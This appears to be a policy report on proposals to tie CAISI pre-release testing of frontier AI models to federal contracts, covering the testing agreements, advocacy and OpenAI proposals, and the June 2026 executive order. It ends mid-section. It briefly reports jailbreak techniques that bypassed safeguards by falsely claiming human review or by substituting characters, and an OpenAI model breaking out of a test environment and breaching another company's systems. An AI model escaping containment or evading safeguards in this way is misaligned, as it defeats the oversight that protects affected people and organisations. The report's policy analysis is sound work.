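# Making CAISI Pre-Deployment Testing a Condition of Federal AI Contracts

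## What is CAISI, and what did developers agree to in 2024?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is better known for measurement science and for technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. CAISI works mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers give the office access to these models under voluntary agreements, and they can release a model even if the testers find problems with it.

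In 2026 an advocacy group and a leading developer proposed that only developers or models that go through the government's tests be eligible for federal contracts. Such a rule, called a testing condition in this report, would link CAISI's handful of research agreements with AI companies to the federal purchasing rules, which developed separately.

The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Below, "CAISI" refers to the office under any of these names, except where the name matters.

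### The institute and the 2024 memoranda

The institute grew out of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. The Commerce Department announced it two days later, housed it at NIST, and in February 2024 named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser, as its director. Congress did not establish it by statute. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), a trade-press article, lists the office's lack of permanent legal standing as one of its weaknesses. Because the office rests on a departmental decision, a commerce secretary can rename or redirect it, as one soon did.

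On August 29, 2024, the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The main public account of them is NIST's press release from that day, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Government and company researchers would work together on ways to measure the models' capabilities and risks and to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

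A developer with a nearly finished model gives government evaluators access to it. The evaluators test the model and report their findings to the developer, who decides what to do next. NIST mentioned no power to delay or block a release, and no score that a model must reach before release.

The office's feedback can still change a product even though the office has no power to veto it. SecureWorld reports that in the office's work with Anthropic, testing showed that a user could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that human review had already taken place, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic patched both weaknesses. But it had its own reasons to do so, and the example is little evidence of what a developer would do if a fix were expensive or delayed a launch.

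NIST announced the memoranda without publishing their text. In its release, NIST did not give a minimum number of days for testing before a launch or define a "major" new model, so it is unclear whether a mid-sized update counts. NIST also did not say whether evaluators would receive copies of the models with the safeguards removed, who in government could see the results, or how either side could end the arrangement.

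The agreements' legal form is clearer. They are memoranda of understanding, which usually record what two parties intend to do without giving either a claim in court if the other stops. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) called them non-legally binding. That is the journalist's description, apparently based on the ordinary meaning of the term, and NIST's release neither confirms nor contradicts it.

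The office used a firmer kind of agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. They announced a partnership in February 2025, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. A CRADA is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner under a technology-transfer statute. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, and the two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions. Scale helped write a test of 600 chemistry questions, which it released in October 2026. Because Scale was not providing access to an unreleased frontier model of its own, its contract does not indicate what terms OpenAI and Anthropic accepted.

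If a contract requires a company to take part in CAISI testing, a purchasing official has to check that it does. A non-binding memorandum with unpublished terms gives the official little to check against. An outsider couldn't tell whether a company with such a memorandum had given evaluators more than brief access to a single model.

### New names and more developers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first renaming on June 3, 2025, in his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, whose full title calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he had said at an awards ceremony a week earlier that companies want a place to go where someone has checked a model, and that "we're not going to regulate it".

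The institute's core mission seems mostly to have continued under the new name, as MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would keep operating within the agency, and the testing agreements survived, but its stated purpose narrowed. Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on national security risks that evaluators can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. He also gave it work that has little to do with the safety of American developers' systems: assessing foreign AI systems, looking for backdoors in them, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

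NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on May 5, 2026 that three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, had agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release and to collaborate with it on research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 AI policy programme. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies the earlier partnerships as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so the 2024 release may no longer describe the two companies' obligations accurately.

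The 2026 announcement explains how the testing works in more detail than the 2024 one. Developers frequently give CAISI copies of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. This lets evaluators test what the model can do, since a model that refuses to explain how to break into a network may still be able to. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce gives regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

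By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so the arrangement was in regular use. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before a release or how they were divided among the developers.

The second announcement is vaguer than the first about the agreements' legal form. NIST called them "agreements" throughout and did not specify whether they are memoranda, CRADAs or something else. SecureWorld describes them as voluntary, though its headline says the companies are "subject to" reviews. It also concludes that every major American frontier lab now takes part, which slightly overstates participation, since Meta was not among the five companies. Four weeks after the announcement, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on models with strong cyber capabilities, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial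 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but CAISI still describes its agreements as voluntary.

Meanwhile, NIST was dropping the word "safety" from the rest of its work on AI. The National (2026) reported on June 1 that the agency's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that the Biden administration had helped set up, had been renamed the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). By the following day, NIST had also dropped "artificial" from the title of its general page on artificial intelligence, renaming it *Super intelligence* (2017, the year the page was first published).

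CAISI's renaming to CAISSI almost certainly followed from the same order. NIST's page under the new name is undated, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) already used the full new title on October 12. If the order caused the renaming, the change came within about two weeks of it. On October 28, FedScoop still called the centre "recently renamed".

Despite its new name, the centre still deals with AI in general, not only with machines that outthink people, which is what researchers usually mean by superintelligence. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order told agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their official documents, and that the new term covers exactly the systems that federal law already defines as AI. Statutes keep the old term for now. The centre's duties also changed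 little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same duties as Lutnick's 2025 list in the new vocabulary, including "voluntary agreements" with developers. By November, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no new public reports.

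### How a federal purchase works

Neither the 2024 announcement nor the May 2026 announcement mentions government purchasing. Under the terms NIST has published, a developer could stop cooperating with CAISI and still sell to federal agencies. A testing condition would change that, but how much depends on where in the purchasing process it applies.

Most federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration issue jointly. Agencies add their own supplements. The administration began to rewrite and shorten the FAR in 2025, but the basic steps of a competitive purchase remain the same.

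A federal purchase begins with officials working out what they need and what the market offers. They then publish a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. It sets out the work, what bidders must submit, the terms of the eventual contract, and the evaluation factors the agency will use to compare offers. Price is nearly always a factor, and technical quality and the bidder's record on earlier contracts are also common. If the agency picks a winner on grounds it didn't publish, a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, or go to court.

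Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, must also decide whether the likely winner is eligible. This includes checking that the company is "responsible" as defined in the FAR, meaning that it has the money and capacity to do the job, an acceptable record of performance and integrity, and any other qualifications required by law. A company that the government has suspended or debarred for misconduct is normally ineligible, however good its offer.

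After the award, the contract's clauses govern. Many are standard clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and an agency can add its own within limits. A contractor that breaches a clause may have to fix the problem at its own expense, and in a serious case the agency can end the contract. An agency generally cannot add a new duty to a signed contract without the contractor's consent.

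A hypothetical Federal Pensions Bureau wants an AI model to summarise claim files for 8,000 caseworkers, and two companies bid. Northgate resells a model whose developer has an agreement with CAISI. Ellery, which built its own model and has never dealt with CAISI, bid a fifth less than Northgate. The bureau could put a testing condition in any of four places.

| Place in the purchase | Invented wording | Effect on Ellery |
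|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | "The developer of the offered model must have a testing agreement with CAISI when the offer is due." | The bureau rejects the offer, whatever its price or quality. |
| Description of the work | "CAISI must have had access to the offered version of the model for 30 days before delivery." | Ellery can bid, but has to get its model to CAISI in time. |
| Evaluation factor | "The bureau will give a higher rating to models that CAISI has tested." | Ellery starts behind and may still win on price. |
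| Contract clause | "The contractor shall ensure that CAISI has access to each new version before caseworkers use it." | Ellery can win now, and must arrange testing before its first update. |

The wording of the requirement matters as much as where it appears. Northgate passes the eligibility rule because its supplier has an agreement, even if CAISI has never tested the version on sale. The second rule closes that gap because it applies to the model rather than the company. Only the contract clause covers what happens when the developer later replaces the model the bureau bought with a newer one. The clause also gives Northgate a duty it cannot meet alone. As a reseller, it cannot give the government access to another company's unreleased model, so it would need a matching promise from the developer.

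All four are access-only conditions. A bidder meets them by giving CAISI access to the model, whatever the tests show. A pass-fail condition would also require a particular result, for instance that the model gave testers no serious help with a cyberattack. Someone would then have to decide what counts as serious help. The agreements NIST has announced provide for feedback to developers, with no mention of marks or certificates.

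The bureau could write any of these sentences into one solicitation, and a change to the FAR could put the same sentence into thousands. In either case, Ellery might protest that the condition shuts out competition without serving a real need of the bureau's. Under the eligibility rule, Ellery could also complain that it might lose the contract because CAISI, an office in another department, had not yet signed an agreement with it. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and NIST has announced no duty on CAISI to accept every developer that asks for one.

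## Who has proposed making the tests a condition of federal contracts?

In a letter to President Trump in the spring of 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed requiring large developers to pass a review before they could win federal contracts. OpenAI made a weaker proposal that spring in its policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It wanted agencies to stop using frontier models that nobody had evaluated, and it did not mention CAISI in the sentences on purchasing.

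### An idea borrowed from cybersecurity

In May 2024, three months before CAISI's first agreements, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) proposed using procurement rules to make suppliers manage the risks of their AI systems. Schoemaker wrote the paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AI companies had made safety commitments to the Biden administration, but the government could not enforce them, and NIST's guidance on AI risk was also voluntary. Contracts offered a way to enforce such standards, because the government awards more than $760 billion of them a year and companies that want a share must accept the terms.

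He used cybersecurity as his model. Congress passed a law on federal information security in 2002, and agencies later wrote NIST's security standards into their contracts. Companies often adopted the same practices in their commercial business.

The Defense Department's experience shows how hard such rules are to enforce. The department at first let contractors vouch for their own security. In 2019 an audit of nine contractors found they were not meeting many required controls, including some of the most basic. The department then proposed on-site checks before any contract award. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, and the revised plan cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker concluded that the government should sort AI systems by risk and audit only where the risk justifies the cost. Outside auditors could do much of the work, but officials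 should keep the final decision.

He was writing about all kinds of AI, from assembly-line sorting arms to missile seekers, and did not propose testing frontier models before release. His paper is a forerunner of the two 2026 documents, but neither cites him, so it may not have been a source for them.

Congress has since put some AI requirements into defence contracting. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026), the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to write security standards for AI systems and apply them to contractors. By June 2027, the department must also develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses. Neither provision requires a developer to have its models tested by CAISI.

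### The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, the group's president, wrote to Trump on May 11, 2026, six days after NIST announced its second round of testing agreements. The press had reported that the administration planned to screen frontier models before release. Officials worried about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks quicker and easier. Carson welcomed the plan and argued that voluntary, developer-led oversight was no longer enough.

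He proposed reviewing companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, as well as frontier developers with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together, which would stop a developer from avoiding review by splitting itself up.

The threshold applies to developers rather than single models because a system's abilities now depend partly on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and partly on the computing power behind it. A threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date. *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026) notes that California's safety reporting law uses a similar developer-based threshold.

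The administration was already focused on cyberattacks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted reviewers to prioritize chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons too. The group also listed dangers that reviewers might add, including models that undermine human oversight, copy themselves without permission or automate AI research.

The contract condition is one of three measures Carson suggested to make the review enforceable immediately. NIST and CAISI would develop the evaluation methods. The government would then make federal contracts conditional on completing the evaluation and "receiving a greenlight for release". Developers would also have to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Carson asked Congress to later create a permanent enforcement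 office in the Commerce Department, which could impose civil penalties and refer serious cases to the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department.

The greenlight makes this a pass-fail condition, but Carson did not say who would give the greenlight. Godoy reports that the group wanted CAISI to take the lead in developing mandatory requirements. Under the letter itself, CAISI would develop methods and play "at a minimum, a technical-advisory role" until Congress can establish a dedicated agency. CAISI could therefore design the tests while another body judges the results.

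Carson's wording also leaves unclear what a developer would lose by failing. Suppose that Northgate, the reseller in the invented pensions purchase, offers a model that got its greenlight last year, and that the developer's newest model has just failed. The wording would fit either a rule that bars only the failed model or one that shuts the developer out of every federal contract until it fixes the problem. For Microsoft or Google, which sell the government much more than AI models, the broader rule would be a very heavy penalty.

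The greenlight also went further than much of the administration wanted. Even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). To address the fear that officials would use such a power for other ends, Carson asked for independent researchers among the experts, a public catalogue of methods and findings with exceptions for trade secrets, and audits by the Government Accountability Office. Reviewers would step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review.

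An obvious reason for that last safeguard was a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, which ended with the government labelling the company a supply chain risk and ordering agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both steps, as Tillipman recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). If officials could also have withheld a greenlight, they would have had another way to pressure the company.

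The group left the contract condition out of two later letters to Trump. On July 30, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and breached another company's systems, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and leaders of other organisations asked for an investigation and for clear rules on evaluation before release. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The group may still support the condition, but has not made it central to its campaign.

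### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's document is dated June 2, 2026, the same day as Trump's executive order on models with strong cyber capabilities. It contains two easily confused proposals, one on releasing models and one on buying them.

The release proposal would legally require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. The requirement would apply even to models that no federal agency wanted to buy. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

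The purchasing proposal comes two pages later, in a list of ways to make society more resilient. OpenAI wants agencies to ban any frontier AI system from government-owned systems and devices unless it has "undergone a recognized safety evaluation". It also wants them to "prohibit procurement of products and services that rely on unevaluated frontier models", but only in "sensitive government contexts".

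OpenAI's condition is close to access-only, because a model can undergo an evaluation and do badly in it. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) describes it as a ban on systems that have not "passed" an evaluation, which is stricter than OpenAI's wording. OpenAI did not say who must recognise the evaluation. Elsewhere in the blueprint it asks CAISI to certify private assessors, so a private assessor's evaluation might count. OpenAI also did not define "sensitive". The term surely includes intelligence work, but an official could argue either way about pension files.

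OpenAI also wants the evaluation to cover the system as the agency would use it, with its safeguards in place. CAISI often tests versions with reduced safeguards, and those tests alone would not be enough.

The two proposals are hard to reconcile if CAISI misses its deadline and a developer releases its model anyway. If agencies must treat the model as unevaluated, the developer loses sales because the government was slow, which looks a lot like a penalty. If agencies can buy it, the government may run a model that nobody outside the company has tested. OpenAI does not address this case.

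In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated reading for the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, Khan (2026) calls the purchasing limit "very reasonable at face-value" and one of the more enforceable ideas in OpenAI's blueprint, because the government controls its own buying. But a recognised evaluation does not yet exist. Khan's broader criticism is that OpenAI presents the duties as a list when they have to be met in order. Agreed measurements, clear definitions and qualified assessors have to come first, and they will take years. An agency that applied the purchasing limit today would have to accept almost any test or buy only from developers that CAISI already works with.

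Khan is more critical of the missed-deadline rule, which would weaken the release requirement most when CAISI was busiest. Khan thinks a short extension would be better than automatic permission.

Some readers were more favourable. Shreeya Deshpande, an analyst at the research firm Everest Group, told CSO Online that the blueprint was "a credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing", but that its success would depend on CAISI's technical capacity and on enforcement. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it obvious that agencies shouldn't adopt frontier models before anyone had evaluated them. He had doubts about the rest of the package. He feared that fines would be too small to matter, that officials would enforce the rules selectively or not at all, and that Congress would override state laws in return for very little.

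OpenAI says the purchasing limit is meant to ensure that AI systems inside government meet proper security and safety standards. Its other interests in the blueprint are a single national framework to replace state laws on frontier safety, and testing by a civilian agency. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) presents civilian testing as the main difference from Trump's order, which assigns risk evaluation to the National Security Agency (NSA). The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, backed OpenAI on this point because he thought mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was less likely to become a licensing system. A month earlier, Ball and Frazier had argued for a voluntary approach in *Kicking the Tires* (2026).

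The purchasing limit seems to matter less to OpenAI. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, set out the blueprint's essential elements in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He asked for a stronger CAISI and one national standard but did not mention a limit on federal purchases.

### How the proposals differ

Americans for Responsible Innovation would use federal contracts to influence what developers release to the public, while OpenAI would use purchasing rules to protect the government's own systems.

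| | Schoemaker, 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 (purchasing limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Suppliers of AI systems to the government | Developers spending $100 million a year on frontier training, or frontier developers earning $500 million a year from AI | Any frontier system on government-owned systems and devices; products built on frontier models for sensitive uses |
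| Trigger | A federal contract | A federal contract, after a review that takes place before public release | An agency's decision to use or buy |
| Test | Compliance with risk management standards, with audits for riskier systems | Evaluation for cyber and weapons risks, using methods from NIST and CAISI | A "recognized safety evaluation" of the system as deployed |
| Consequence | No contract without compliance | No contract without a greenlight | No use or purchase without an evaluation; public release unaffected |
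| Enforcer | Agencies, with help from outside auditors | Contracting agencies, then a new Commerce Department office | Each agency |
| Legal instrument | Procurement rules | Executive action, then a statute | Not specified |

The proposals could produce opposite results in the same purchase. Suppose that Ellery, the newcomer bidding for the pensions contract, spent $60 million on training last year and earned $200 million from AI. Both figures are below the advocacy group's thresholds, and the group says it wants to spare small developers any oversight requirements, so Ellery could presumably bid without a review. OpenAI's purchasing limit does not exempt small developers. If Ellery's model counted as a frontier model and the bureau considered pension files sensitive, the bureau could not buy the model until a recognised evaluator had examined it.

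A developer with no federal customers would lose nothing under either contract condition. Others wanted rules that reach every large developer. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that would legally require such developers to test their models, bring in independent evaluators and publish the results, with fines that rise with global revenue. One enforcement option would let a government agency stop a developer from deploying further models until it corrects a violation. The framework contains no contract condition. Humans First, a conservative group, organised a letter to Trump in May that compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. Steve Bannon, an adviser in Trump's first term, told Axios that the letter called for "mandatory testing and government approval".

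### Would the condition favour large developers?

OpenAI already has a testing agreement with CAISI, so it would have little trouble meeting an access-only condition. A rival without an agreement would have to arrange an evaluation before it could sell to the same agencies. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CSO Online that such rules can become "a moat dressed as maturity", because the largest developers help define the thresholds and audit templates that everyone else must then follow.

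Khan similarly argues that the blueprint's evaluations and audits would make it harder for a start-up to enter the frontier tier. The large developers could also influence the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its measurements with developers and to rely partly on data they supply. The companies would then have a say in what counts as dangerous, even if CAISI writes the final text.

Tillipman notes that developers welcomed Trump's June order because they are already federal suppliers and because accepting voluntary testing is their best argument against compulsory testing. They also expected to help write the terms. The same incentives would apply to a contract condition. Agencies would strengthen these incentives, since none wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major cyber incident. A model the government has tested will look safer to them, whether or not any rule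 requires testing.

Supporters reply that their rules are aimed only at the top of the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes dollar thresholds in its proposal, and OpenAI says that compulsory evaluation should be "narrowly targeted at the most capable systems". These limits protect companies far from the frontier more than those about to reach it. Khan points out that OpenAI has not said where the cutoff would be or who would pay.

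The price of a test is probably not the main obstacle. In the cybersecurity programme that Schoemaker studied, the Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment and certification would cost a supplier about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures. Testing a frontier model is different and surely costs more, but a developer that spends $100 million on training can afford many times $37,000.

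Getting a test at all could be harder, since CAISI has no announced duty to accept every developer that asks. A newcomer with a good model and the money to pay for testing could still miss a bid because CAISI had no time to test it. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models would need an evaluated model to sell in sensitive settings, which at first would probably mean one from a developer that already works with CAISI. The condition would then bring large developers more customers as well as protect them from new competitors.

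Secrecy would make this worse, because a newcomer cannot prepare for a contract test that it isn't allowed to read about. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. They were criticising the unpublished framework under Trump's order, not a contract test, but the same concern applies. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the free-market R Street Institute, so groups on both sides of politics share the worry.

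Tillipman suggests publishing a common method, accrediting outside assessors to apply it, and keeping only the classified details of threats secret. More assessors would mean shorter queues. Khan doubts that outside assessors are needed yet. With about five frontier developers, the government could do the testing itself, perhaps sooner, and without the conflict of interest of a company paying its own assessor. That argument is persuasive while there are only five developers, but a condition that was fair to newcomers would increase the number. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testing would be reasonable if the volume of work grew.

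Large developers would lose much of their advantage if any developer could demand an evaluation within a fixed time and, if the government missed the deadline, bid as though its model had been evaluated. Neither proposal includes such a right. OpenAI's deadline rule comes closest. It lets a developer release a model that CAISI has not finished testing in time, but does not clearly let an agency buy it.

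## Does the June 2026 executive order already make testing a condition in practice?

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, describes its testing scheme as voluntary and does not mention federal contracts. Some critics think the scheme will work as a condition anyway, because developers that want to sell to the government will not feel free to refuse. The public evidence supports only part of this. Officials have put heavy pressure on developers since June through export controls and requests, but there is no public sign that a contract has depended on taking part.

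### What Trump ordered

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the scheme. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the section does not name CAISI. On paper, a developer could join the scheme without taking CAISI's tests.

The agencies first had to write a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a model crosses that threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development, but Tillipman points out that the director can also designate a model whose developer never asked. The designation is a warning about a model's cyber capabilities. It does not certify that the model is safe, and it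 does not take chemical or biological risks into account.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose them together. Some news reports instead count the 30 days back from public release, which can be much later. Suppose Ellery, the newcomer in the invented pensions purchase, plans to give a covered model to several banks on October 1 and to the public in November. The government's access would start no earlier than September 1. Ellery could offer ten days and still be within the order's terms, because 30 days is a maximum.

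The order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out and does not make any test result a bar to release. Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This provision limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and it does not mention government purchasing. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. An agency that made participation a requirement in a solicitation would not contradict the order, but it would need authority from somewhere else.

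### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event hours before it began. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, he told reporters that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Tillipman adds that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned to object. They complained most loudly about the race with China, but they also feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

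The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had also raised that fear in May, before the planned signing. It argued that any point at which officials review models would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it, and it preferred CAISI's existing voluntary tests.

The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). But the two texts were otherwise nearly identical, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). One critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, considered the cut a very small concession and the order a win for officials who worry about safety. That seems right as far as licensing goes. A shorter window makes taking part less burdensome,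 but the signed order kept the classified threshold and the NSA's role, and the sentence disclaiming a licence was already in the draft that the objectors stopped.

The leading developers accepted the order. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access to its covered models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic called the order an important step.

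### Two releases in June

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, reports that this forced the company to remove them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says that a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the controls, and that officials had not relied on formal tests or an agreed threshold.

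OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. On June 26, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress concludes that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is an inference, though a reasonable one. Both episodes show that a developer could not count on releasing a model when it chose, despite the disclaimer in Section 3. They are poor evidence that testing is a condition of federal contracts, because export controls apply to a company whether or not it sells to the government, and nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI's federal sales over GPT-5.6. Neither episode depended on the voluntary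 framework, which officials had not yet finished.

### A framework that only some companies have read

Officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, so many people expected to read the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it.

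The next day, staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nvidia's staff also took part, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) says that companies without an invitation remained uninformed. On September 10, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the White House had still not released the text. The latest clear public account of the framework's status is *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The text was still unreleased when it appeared on October 13, and it listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. Officials had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments while they carried out the order.

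Under the order, the framework should contain rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and a way to pick trusted partners. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the companies with CAISI agreements would have little new to do. A company that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

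The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria or the reasons for a result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on who judges the models. The NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The article proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, and acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost.

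Secrecy makes the framework awkward to use as an open contract condition. The hypothetical Federal Pensions Bureau could hardly require bidders to comply with terms that some of them are not allowed to read. But it could quietly prefer a developer it knew was taking part, and a losing bidder would have trouble discovering this.

### The September accord and the task force

On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the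 accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The accord created no new legal duty, and Mascellino's account mentions neither government testing nor any effect on contracts. CAISI might be able to serve as the outside evaluator, but so might a private firm that the developer pays. The signatories also differ from the testing partners that NIST has announced. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed but are not among CAISI's five announced partners. An agency therefore could not use the accord to identify tested models.

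Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The other officials include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

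The 120 days run until mid-February 2027, so in early December the task force was not yet halfway through. It could recommend a contract condition, most obviously starting with the Pentagon, but its announced programme does not commit it to doing so. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the accord's launch the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

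### Has taking part decided any contract?

Tillipman makes the most detailed case that federal buying will turn the voluntary scheme into a requirement. She thinks a better rating for participating developers may at first be more powerful than an eligibility rule, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate.

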